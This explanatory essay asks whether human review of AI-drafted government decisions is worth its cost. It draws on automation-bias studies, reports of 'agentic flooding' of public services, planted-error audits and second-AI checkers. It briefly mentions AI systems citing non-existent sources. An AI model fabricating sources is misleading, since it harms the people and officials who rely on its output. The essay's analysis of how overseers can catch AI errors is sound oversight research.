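Most of this result comes from reviewers overriding correct drafts. At the lower error rate, these wrong overrides cost £19.90 a case, about four times as much as the official's time. If reviewers never overrode a correct draft, the break-even error rate would fall from 4% to about 0.8%. If reviews were free but reviewers made the same mistakes, the break-even rate would fall only to 3.2%, the point below which reviewers spoil more drafts than they correct.

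The agency can't simply tell reviewers to override less, though, because reviewers who are more reluctant to disagree also let more errors through. An official who signs everything catches no errors and introduces none, so the review has no benefit to offset the cost of the signature.

Cheaper reviews can also be worse value. With 50 reviewers, a 4.5-minute check costs only £2.25. But if the detection rate falls to 30% and reviewers still wrongly override 2% of correct drafts, a review that gained £6 at the 5% error rate now loses £6.25.

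The result also depends on the assumption that both mistakes cost £1,000. When a draft recommends refusing a disability benefit, missing an error deprives a disabled person of income they need, while overriding a correct draft means the public pays someone who doesn't qualify. Many people would count the first mistake as much worse. If it costs £10,000 and the second still costs £1,000, review gains £5.10 a case even when only 0.5% of drafts are wrong. When a draft recommends payment, wrongly overriding it is the mistake that hurts a disabled person. It might therefore be worth employing the same officials to check refusals but not approvals.

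In an asylum case, a wrong refusal can send someone back to be killed. With a loss that large, £5 of an official's time hardly matters, and an agency should spend far more on each review if doing so catches more errors. But the size of the loss doesn't justify review by itself, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides a correct grant of asylum also puts a life at risk. If both mistakes cost £1 million and 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewers in the table cause a net loss of almost £17,000 a case. They would have to become much better at telling right drafts from wrong ones before their reviews did more good than harm.

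Officials who refuse to put a price on a life, or on the value to a claimant of having a person consider their case, can instead compare the number of errors that review corrects with the number it introduces. At the 0.5% error rate, 167,000 hours of review correct 3,000 errors, or about 56 hours for each, and introduce 19,900 new ones. This comparison does not override a legal right to a human decision. Where people have that right, the agency still has to work out how many officials it needs to honour it properly, which for the invented agency is 111, not 50.

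The calculation also depends on an average error rate. Among claims where 30% of the drafts are wrong, the same reviewers would gain £161 a case, which is a reason to choose which claims they read. The error rate also has to be reliable, and the agency can't get it by counting overrides, because that count leaves out errors the reviewers missed and includes correct drafts they wrongly changed. The agency would have to pay experienced officials to decide some claims again from the original evidence, without seeing the draft.

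### AI also makes it cheaper to apply

Claimants can also use AI to file appeals. A Computer Weekly columnist reckons that appealing against a council tax band, the category that sets a household's local tax, now takes one click and costs about 12p. In the invented agency, a ten-minute review of that appeal would cost about 40 times as much as sending it.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines whether this is already straining public services. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

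The search covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then collected evidence on each one and criticised the result, and a person reviewed the cases before they entered the dataset. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a statement from the government or another reputable source attributing the change to AI. The search produced 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than one in twenty of the candidates.

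Government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and did the rest by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes occurring in 42. At some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, caseloads rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

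Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of these surges. Demand for some services started rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time. Because they collected only positive cases, the dataset can't show how common flooding is, and it probably misses surges that nobody publicly blamed on AI. The lead author reviewed the cases with no independent second coder and followed the model's recommendation 98% of the time.

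They argue that any other explanation would need officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But officials everywhere could make the same mistake because they read the same news about AI, and because AI is convenient to blame for a backlog. The evidence on complexity is better, since the submissions themselves can show signs of AI use. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* describes a Dutch case in which a municipality and a court both spent a great deal of time refuting arguments that cited non-existent sources, probably invented by ChatGPT.

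Tribunals report similar problems. Australia's workplace tribunal says that AI-assisted claims helped drive a 70% rise in its workload over three years (The Next Web, *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. The tribunal awarded $80, but someone still had to read the claim closely to reach that figure.

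Total review time is the number of claims multiplied by the time each takes to review, so increases in both compound. If the invented agency received 50% more claims, and each took 15 minutes to review instead of 10, it would need 250 reviewers instead of 111. Its 50 reviewers would have only three of the 15 minutes needed for each claim.

Some of this demand is legitimate. Complicated forms have always kept some entitled people from claiming benefits, and AI helps them apply. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it could run short of money if more entitled people claimed.

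Governments responded explicitly in over half of the 84 cases. In 14 they made applying harder, for example by blocking submissions from certain internet addresses. Such barriers are quick to set up, but they discourage poorer and less confident people most. In 21 cases governments introduced AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step such as detecting fake medical certificates. These tools can save reviewers work, but a tool that only drafts decisions faster does not, because a person still has to check the drafts.

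Naito proposes limiting how many submissions each verified person can make, and making people wait longer if they exceed their allowance or send unusually heavy files. In a simulation with assumed inputs, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. A company with fifty patent applications can probably bear the wait, but a disabled person waiting for money to live on might have an unusually heavy file because of a long medical history.

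The strain so far is moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues think services are unlikely to collapse. They expect the greatest near-term risk in services, such as courts and tax offices, that offer applicants money but whose complicated procedures have put people off. Disability benefits often fit that description too.

### Can an agency afford to keep a human in the loop?

Staff cuts, like rising demand, leave less time to review each decision. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called always keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted the tools to do the work and then report back to people.

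Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Rojas works in IT and security, and the safeguards he described were for computer networks, although he called a human in the loop untenable "in our industry or in government". The Agriculture Department also funds food assistance for poor families, and Will quotes nothing from him about decisions on who gets it. Rojas also said that agents should have minimal privileges, and that the department should let them run without a person only if it has a very good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. Those conditions limit the damage an agent can do, which reduces the loss from an uncaught error in the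 formula. If an agent wrongly cuts off a laptop, a technician can often fix the problem the same day. The harm from a wrongly refused benefit claim is much harder to limit, because the claimant may have missed rent by the time anyone notices.

The two officials were partly answering different questions. Phogat is right that a department remains responsible for what its software does, but that doesn't give it more people to check the output, and as Rojas says, it can't review everything without staff. If the software decides people's claims, though, the shortage could equally be a reason to hire reviewers or automate fewer decisions.

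## Why do reviewers defer to the machine, and what reduces it?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve whatever the software recommends, so hiring more reviewers to give each of them more time may not be enough. Psychologists have studied this deference since the 1990s, first with aircraft instruments and more recently with chatbots. They have found several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

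### Overlooking what is on the screen

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. In it, 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers warned these students that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and told everyone that the ordinary gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

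Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them. In psychology, an omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error is following the machine's wrong instruction. A benefits officer makes an omission error by overlooking a condition that the software left out of its summary, and a commission error by signing a refusal that the medical report contradicts.

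Blind trust doesn't explain this very well. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. In a follow-up, she asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer indicated a problem in one engine while its gauges indicated a problem in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. So the students in the simulator probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing what they showed. That is mildly encouraging, because a department can put evidence in front of its officials more easily than it can change what they trust.

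Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve total results even when its users show automation bias.

Language models produce the same pattern. In experiments from 2026, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. When people without a time limit consulted it, they followed its correct answers 80.3% of the time and its wrong answers 74.6% of the time, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People did somewhat better in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the model had low confidence. They adopted its correct suggestions 77.0% of the time and its wrong ones 61.0% of the time.

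Expertise reduces deference to the machine, but not enough to rely on. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong more often than a radiology department would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how radiologists would perform with a real product. But a benefits department can't assume that experience will stop its senior officers from deferring to a wrong recommendation.

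### Errors too rare to keep looking for

People get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, a long-standing finding that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. An official who checks 40 drafts a day will meet two errors a day if 5% of the drafts are wrong, but only one a week if 0.5% are wrong.

Better software can make its reviewers less accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of the recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended.

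The earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost kept the detection rate at 60% as the software improved. If reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer, the calculation overstated the value of reviewing good software.

An obvious failure can make reviewers pay attention again. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI's citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The interviews don't show whether this renewed attention outlasts the failure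 that prompted it, so a department has little basis for relying on one embarrassing error to keep its staff alert for months.

### Lost practice, and Spatola's argument about speed

Officials who rarely decide a case from scratch may become less able to do so. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, describes gradual loss of manual skills as one of several persistent problems with automation that affect experts as much as novices.

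Social psychologist Spatola (2026), writing about government in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that tools built for speed, especially those that give direct answers, encourage people to rely on them more over time. Users are then less able to detect even obvious errors in a tool's guidance. An agency that measured only throughput would see a success while its reviewers got worse at catching errors.

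The main evidence is an earlier study, *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), which compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. Spatola reports that people who had come to rely on the chatbot were worse at noticing when it went wrong. That supports the warning about weaker error detection but doesn't establish a loss of skill. The participants may still have been able to solve the problems but stopped trying, much as Skitka's students stopped looking at their gauges. To tell which, a department would have to remove the software for a few cases and see whether officials still decided them as well as before.

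The study also tested people using a chatbot, not experienced officials. Dell'Acqua found a similar effect in recruiters, as the better tool made them less careful. But Skitka's students got more right in total with the aid, even though they became worse at catching its mistakes, so Spatola's finding alone doesn't justify rejecting a fast tool. It is a good reason to test, as Spatola advises, whether officials can still detect failures after long use.

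A department could also ask each official to decide one case a week without a draft, to stay in practice. In the invented agency, where an unaided decision takes 30 minutes and a proper check takes ten, this would add 20 minutes to a week of about 200 cases, or 0.1 minutes a case. One case a week is a guess at how much practice is enough.

### When agreeing is the sensible choice

Some deference is reasonable. If checking takes time and the machine is nearly always right, a sensible reviewer stops checking at some point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out where that point is.

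Suppose a draft has a probability *q* of containing an error, and finding an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average. Fixing it takes *R* minutes, while an error that escapes costs somebody *c* minutes later. The first minute of checking then has roughly a *q*/*κ* chance of finding an error, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. That minute is worth spending only if

q > κ / (c − R)

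With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it and 600 to deal with it if the worker misses it, the threshold is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, the worker should check for about nine minutes. By then the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%, and more checking would take more time than it saved.

While the software's error rate is above the threshold, improving the software therefore shortens a sensible worker's checks but doesn't reduce the share of errors that escape, because the worker takes the whole improvement as saved time. The department can instead reduce escaped errors by making errors easier to find, which lowers the threshold. This fits a finding in the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

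Lijo counts the harm from an escaped error no matter who bears it, but an official may count only their own share. If a different team handles appeals, a wrong refusal might mean an hour of correspondence for the official who signed it and months without money for the claimant. Using 60 minutes in the formula instead of 600 raises the threshold to 10%. With 5% of drafts wrong, an official who cared only about their own workload wouldn't check anything. Nothing is wrong with this official's perception or reasoning, so a course on automation bias wouldn't help.

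Most officials care about claimants, but the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

Deference is sensible only if the reviewer knows roughly how often the machine is wrong. Lijo tested the effect of a false error rate on an AI reviewer checking figures in short company briefs. When told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Benefits officers may behave differently from an AI reviewer with explicit costs in its instructions, but a department that passed on a supplier's inflated accuracy figure could well have the same effect on its staff.

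### Disagreeing takes longer

In many offices an official can accept a draft in one click, but to override it must write down reasons and perhaps get a manager's approval. The hurried patent examiners in Naito's paper faced a similar imbalance.

Lijo's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a missed error takes up 60 minutes of the official's time. If the paperwork for an override raises the time needed to fix an error from 10 minutes to 40, checking saves the official time only if more than 25% of drafts are wrong. If the paperwork takes the full hour, checking never saves time, however bad the software is. Spatola writes that productivity targets and approval from superiors can also make reliance on automation "socially and cognitively rational". An official who overrides the software also takes a visible personal risk, since reviewers often get the blame.

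A department could narrow the gap in effort between agreeing and overriding by asking for a short reason in both cases. An official who agrees would name the evidence that supports the draft, which at least requires opening the file. Some officials would paste the same sentence every time, and the experiments described here did not test the idea. Making overrides quicker is probably the safer first step, and it saves time.

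### What an agreement rate can't show

Managers who worry about deference often start by measuring the rate at which reviewers agree with the software. Suppose reviewers change 1% of drafts. If 5% of the drafts were wrong, the reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors. If only 1% were wrong, they could have caught every error.

The word "at most" is necessary because some changes may be mistakes. In each row below, reviewers change 100 of 10,000 drafts.

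| Reviewers | Wrong drafts | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with good software | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, with worse software | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Changing drafts at random, with the worse software | 500 | 5 | 95 | 590 |

All three groups agree with the software 99% of the time, and the reviewers in the last row make the software's results worse. Schmitz followed a language model's recommendation in 98% of cases when compiling the data on agentic flooding. That figure alone doesn't show whether Schmitz read good recommendations carefully or mixed ones quickly.

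Setting a target for the override rate would be a poor remedy, because officials who must change 3% of drafts can meet it by changing correct ones.

### Planting errors among the cases

A department can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work and counting how many they find. Staff copy closed cases whose right outcome is certain, put a mistake in each draft, and mix the copies into the normal work without telling reviewers which they are. The department withdraws each planted case before any letter goes out.

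Suppose reviewers change 1% of ordinary drafts and catch 20 of 100 planted errors. Their detection rate is about 20%, so if all their changes were correct, about 5% of the ordinary drafts were wrong and they missed most of those errors. If they had caught 98 planted errors, about 1% of the ordinary drafts would have been wrong and they would have caught nearly all the errors. Reviewers who changed 1% of drafts at random would catch about one of the planted errors.

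A hundred planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which would put the software's error rate between about 3.5% and 7.5%. The department also needs to include some copied cases with correct drafts, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change.

If one case in every hundred is a planted error, an official in the invented agency would see about 90 of them a year. That is enough for a rough individual score, which would give a named official some evidence that they are really checking the cases they sign. Planted errors could also reduce the problem of errors being rare. If 0.5% of real drafts are wrong, planting one more error in every hundred cases roughly triples the number reviewers see.

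The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult to achieve. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A department that planted only wrong dates and sums would probably overestimate its officials, who might never notice a missing page of medical evidence. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

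### What the remedies cost

Every remedy takes time, whether or not it improves accuracy. The estimates below use the invented agency, where an official can check six drafts an hour at ten minutes each.

| Remedy | Extra minutes per case | Cases per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day's training a year | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| One planted error per 100 cases | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| A second AI that flags one draft in 20 for another ten-minute look | 0.5 | 5.7 |
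| A written reason for agreeing | 1 | 5.5 |
| A second human reader | 10 | 3.0 |
| Deciding the case before opening the draft | 22 | 1.9 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer spends 30 minutes deciding the case and two minutes comparing the result with the draft, which would make the agency slower than it was before it bought the software.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Governments promise accountability, and it may also reduce deference. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues likewise conclude in their guide that accountability mechanisms seem to counteract some of the bias.

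The result didn't carry over cleanly to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in the kind of airline-style cockpit they regularly used, and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Putting an official's name on a refusal letter is a way of imposing accountability. It also doesn't specify what the official is accountable for, which will be speed if their manager asks only how many files they cleared.

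In an experiment by Shaw and Nave with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of everything it said.

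The improvement was large, but these people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Part of the gain had nothing to do with the chatbot, because the same group also did much better on a problem they had to solve without it (64.2% against 42.4%).

Benefits officers rarely get such feedback, because claimants may take months to appeal and many never do. The department could provide it the same day by planting errors in drafts, since it would already know the right answers. Telling an official that they missed an error takes seconds, but if it makes them check the next draft more carefully, the department has to give them the ten minutes a proper check takes.

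### Training, and telling people to check

A day's training is the cheapest item in the table, and the evidence for it is fairly good, though limited. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared three kinds of training in another simulator experiment. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes.

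Students who were told only that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 2.59 for those who were told about the bias. Neither ordering people to verify nor displaying "Verify" beside every instruction made a reliable difference. A warning banner on a benefits officer's screen would probably make little difference either.

The training reduced commission errors, where students accept wrong advice from the aid, but not omission errors, where they miss something the aid left out. Students took the test soon after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Alberdi et al. (2009) object more broadly that organisations favour training and new procedures because they assume people rely too much on the machine, when behaviour that looks like over-reliance can have other causes. For instance, an official may defer because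 they don't have enough time, which training can't fix.

### Deciding first

If officials record their own judgment before they see the draft, the draft shouldn't influence that judgment, but they still have to decide what to do when the two disagree. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a study in which physicians answered on their own, then saw a language model's answer and then its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. All the physicians answered on their own first, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

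The order in which the reviewer and the AI give their opinions may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 clinical trial that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

Some designs make people stop and think without asking them for a full decision, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions for AI-written plans and drafts and found few statistically reliable differences in over-reliance between them. Zerilli and colleagues warn that the more a system forces officials to pay attention, the less they tend to like it.

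Having officials decide before they read the draft takes much too long to do in every case. If they did it for one case in a hundred, it would take about 0.2 minutes per case, averaged over all cases. The department could then measure how often officials abandoned a correct judgment after reading a wrong draft, which it can't learn from agreement rates or planted errors.

### Showing the evidence instead of the argument

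Most of the evidence on whether explanations reduce deference is discouraging, although suppliers often offer them as the answer. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. The physicians in the blood disease study did no better after they saw the model's reasoning.

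An explanation may even make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen on which people check an AI agent's work so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the redesign had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Such a redesign could still be worth having because it frees time for an agency to use elsewhere, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard.

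Showing reviewers evidence works better than showing them the AI's argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts when the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's judgment or reasoning helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing them only the search results and relevant evidence also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong, with accuracy of 64.0% against 61.5%.

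This fits Skitka's finding that people weigh sources sensibly when they see both. A benefits department could show the relevant paragraphs of the medical report first and the recommendation afterwards, or leave the recommendation out. This could also save time, because finding those paragraphs is much of the work in a slow check. The Home Office's pilot tool did the opposite by summarising asylum interviews without references to the transcript. But the software selects the paragraphs, so an official may never see a relevant one that it leaves out.

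### Minimum review times

If officials are rushing, the department could require them to spend at least ten minutes on a draft before approving it. If they now take 4.5 minutes per draft, this would cut the number of cases they can review by more than half.

Shaw and Nave's work suggests that such a rule would help, but not by reducing deference. They gave some people 30 seconds for each problem and others as long as they liked. Overall accuracy was 38.9% with the limit and 51.9% without it. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often in both groups (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Extra time helped people when they were already thinking for themselves, but it didn't lead them to question the chatbot's answers.

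A ten-minute minimum can't make officials read a file, because they can open it, do something else for nine minutes and then sign. The minimum is better understood as a limit on managers, who could no longer assign an official two hundred files a day.

### A second reader

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. The second review doubles the time spent on each case, which halves the agency's throughput. The 84% figure holds only if the second reviewer works as hard as the first would alone and doesn't miss the same errors.

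In a training experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka and her colleagues found that the pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. People often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. If two officials each know that the other will check a file, both have an excuse to skim it.

The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which probably distracted them, and the pairs sat together watching the same aid. A department could instead have the second official decide without seeing the draft or the first official's view, which would make it less likely that both follow the same wrong suggestion. The crew experiment didn't test this arrangement. It would also take 30 minutes a case instead of ten, so it is realistic only for a few serious decisions.

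### A second AI

A second AI can read every file for very little money, and its reviews don't get worse from boredom. It adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

An AI checker often makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, particularly if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. Buying the checker from a different company should therefore help, but perhaps less as both products improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places, so combining them brought only small gains.

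Litvak's result is more encouraging. Together, the AI reviewers caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. Each noticed some that the others missed. But combining all their complaints also combines their false alarms, which someone has to read.

False alarms can also be a problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged compliance work that came with a record of how it was done. Longer and more elaborate records made some overseers confidently reject correct work, though they did not make them miss errors. If a checker wrongly flagged 10% of the invented agency's 950,000 correct drafts, officials would need almost 16,000 hours to review the flagged drafts.

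With a good AI checker, though, far fewer officials could correct about as many errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food benefit programme, assumes that an AI flags 80% of detectable errors, that 80% of its flags are right, and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If those rates held for the invented agency's 50,000 wrong drafts, the AI would raise 50,000 flags. Six officials could handle them and would correct 32,000 errors, slightly more than the number 111 officials catch by reading everything.

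Those percentages are assumptions. If the checker shared most of the first system's blind spots and flagged only 20% of its errors, the officials would correct 8,000. In the simulation, ordinary reviews also helped, because they can find errors that the AI doesn't flag. Even when the AI caught every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions met the programme's accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, while 27 met it when people also carried out ordinary reviews.

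Before relying on a second AI to check the first, a department should test it on actual mistakes the drafting system has made, which officials can find by deciding some old cases again. Errors invented by staff aren't a sufficient test, because the second AI might catch all of them and still miss every case where the drafting system misread a medical report.

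## Do people with algorithmic advice decide better in controlled studies?

People who sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice may still decide better with its advice than without it, but they may also decide worse than the machine would by itself. To find out, researchers need to compare people deciding alone, the machine deciding alone, and people deciding with the machine's advice.

Suppose benefits officers working alone get 10% of claims wrong, the software alone gets 5% wrong, and officers using the software get 7% wrong. The officers could reach 7% by correcting 40% of the software's errors and wrongly rejecting about 4% of its correct recommendations. Researchers would correctly conclude that the software helps if they compared officers with and without it, and that the officers do harm if they compared the software with and without officers.

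*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic recommendations made more accurate predictions than people without them, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. Laboratory experiments often produce this pattern. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. The combination did best in only 16 of them.

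*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest pooled analysis, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat that baseline when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall below it when the AI alone outperformed people. The experiments predate today's models, and AI alone now beats people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person should help less often now.

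### Why one of the three is usually missing

Studies of real officials rarely test the official alone, the tool alone, and the two together. The law often reserves the decision for a person, so researchers can't let the tool decide alone. Once an agency has adopted a tool, it seldom withholds it from a random group of cases, so researchers also have no comparison group of officials deciding without it.

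Researchers also struggle to find out which decisions were right, because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. When a judge detains a defendant, no one learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, a benefits department seldom learns whether the people it refused were entitled to the money if they never appealed.

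In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how much a trial can establish despite these gaps. They used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the arrestee without a deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

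Their method relies on the random assignment. Say a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it. In the first group, the judge releases 700 people who then stay out of trouble, and in the second, 720. Nobody knows how many harmless people the judge made pay bail. But random assignment gives both groups about the same number of harmless people, so the second group must contain about 20 fewer needless bail orders. The researchers can therefore measure how much the score changes the number of mistakes, even though they don't know the total in either group.

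The researchers could only put limits on how decisions based on the score alone would have turned out. Where the score recommended release but the judge ordered bail, they had to allow for the possibility that all of those defendants would have misbehaved if released, or that none would have.

In 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it and 76% of the time after seeing it. So the judge paid some attention to it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge was wrong. Following the recommendation alone would probably have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well without it. An earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found the judge's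 decisions better unless misconduct counted as much worse than needless harshness.

The score performed poorly partly because of where the county set the threshold for recommending bail. Among cases the judge decided without the score, the recommendation was bail in 36.5%, while the judge ordered it in 25.2%. A score can rank people accurately and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. If that happened in Dane County, changing the threshold would fix part of the problem. The figures cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method, so they don't settle whether the score is any good.

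### A risk score in child protection

The best field evidence that officials and an algorithm can work well together comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022.

People such as teachers, police officers and doctors report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers go through the new reports and decide which families to investigate. They can't visit every family, and they investigate about 30%.

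The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Using the tool was voluntary, and the teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

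Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a household that was reported again stayed in its group. The trial covered 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial.

Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, an average that includes the many children who came to no serious harm with or without the score. The drop was concentrated among the worst affected. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell by 60%, which Grimon and Mills put at about 20 fewer children.

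When teams had the score, they chose different families to investigate, and apparently chose better. They did not investigate more families, or even more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than when teams had no score. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

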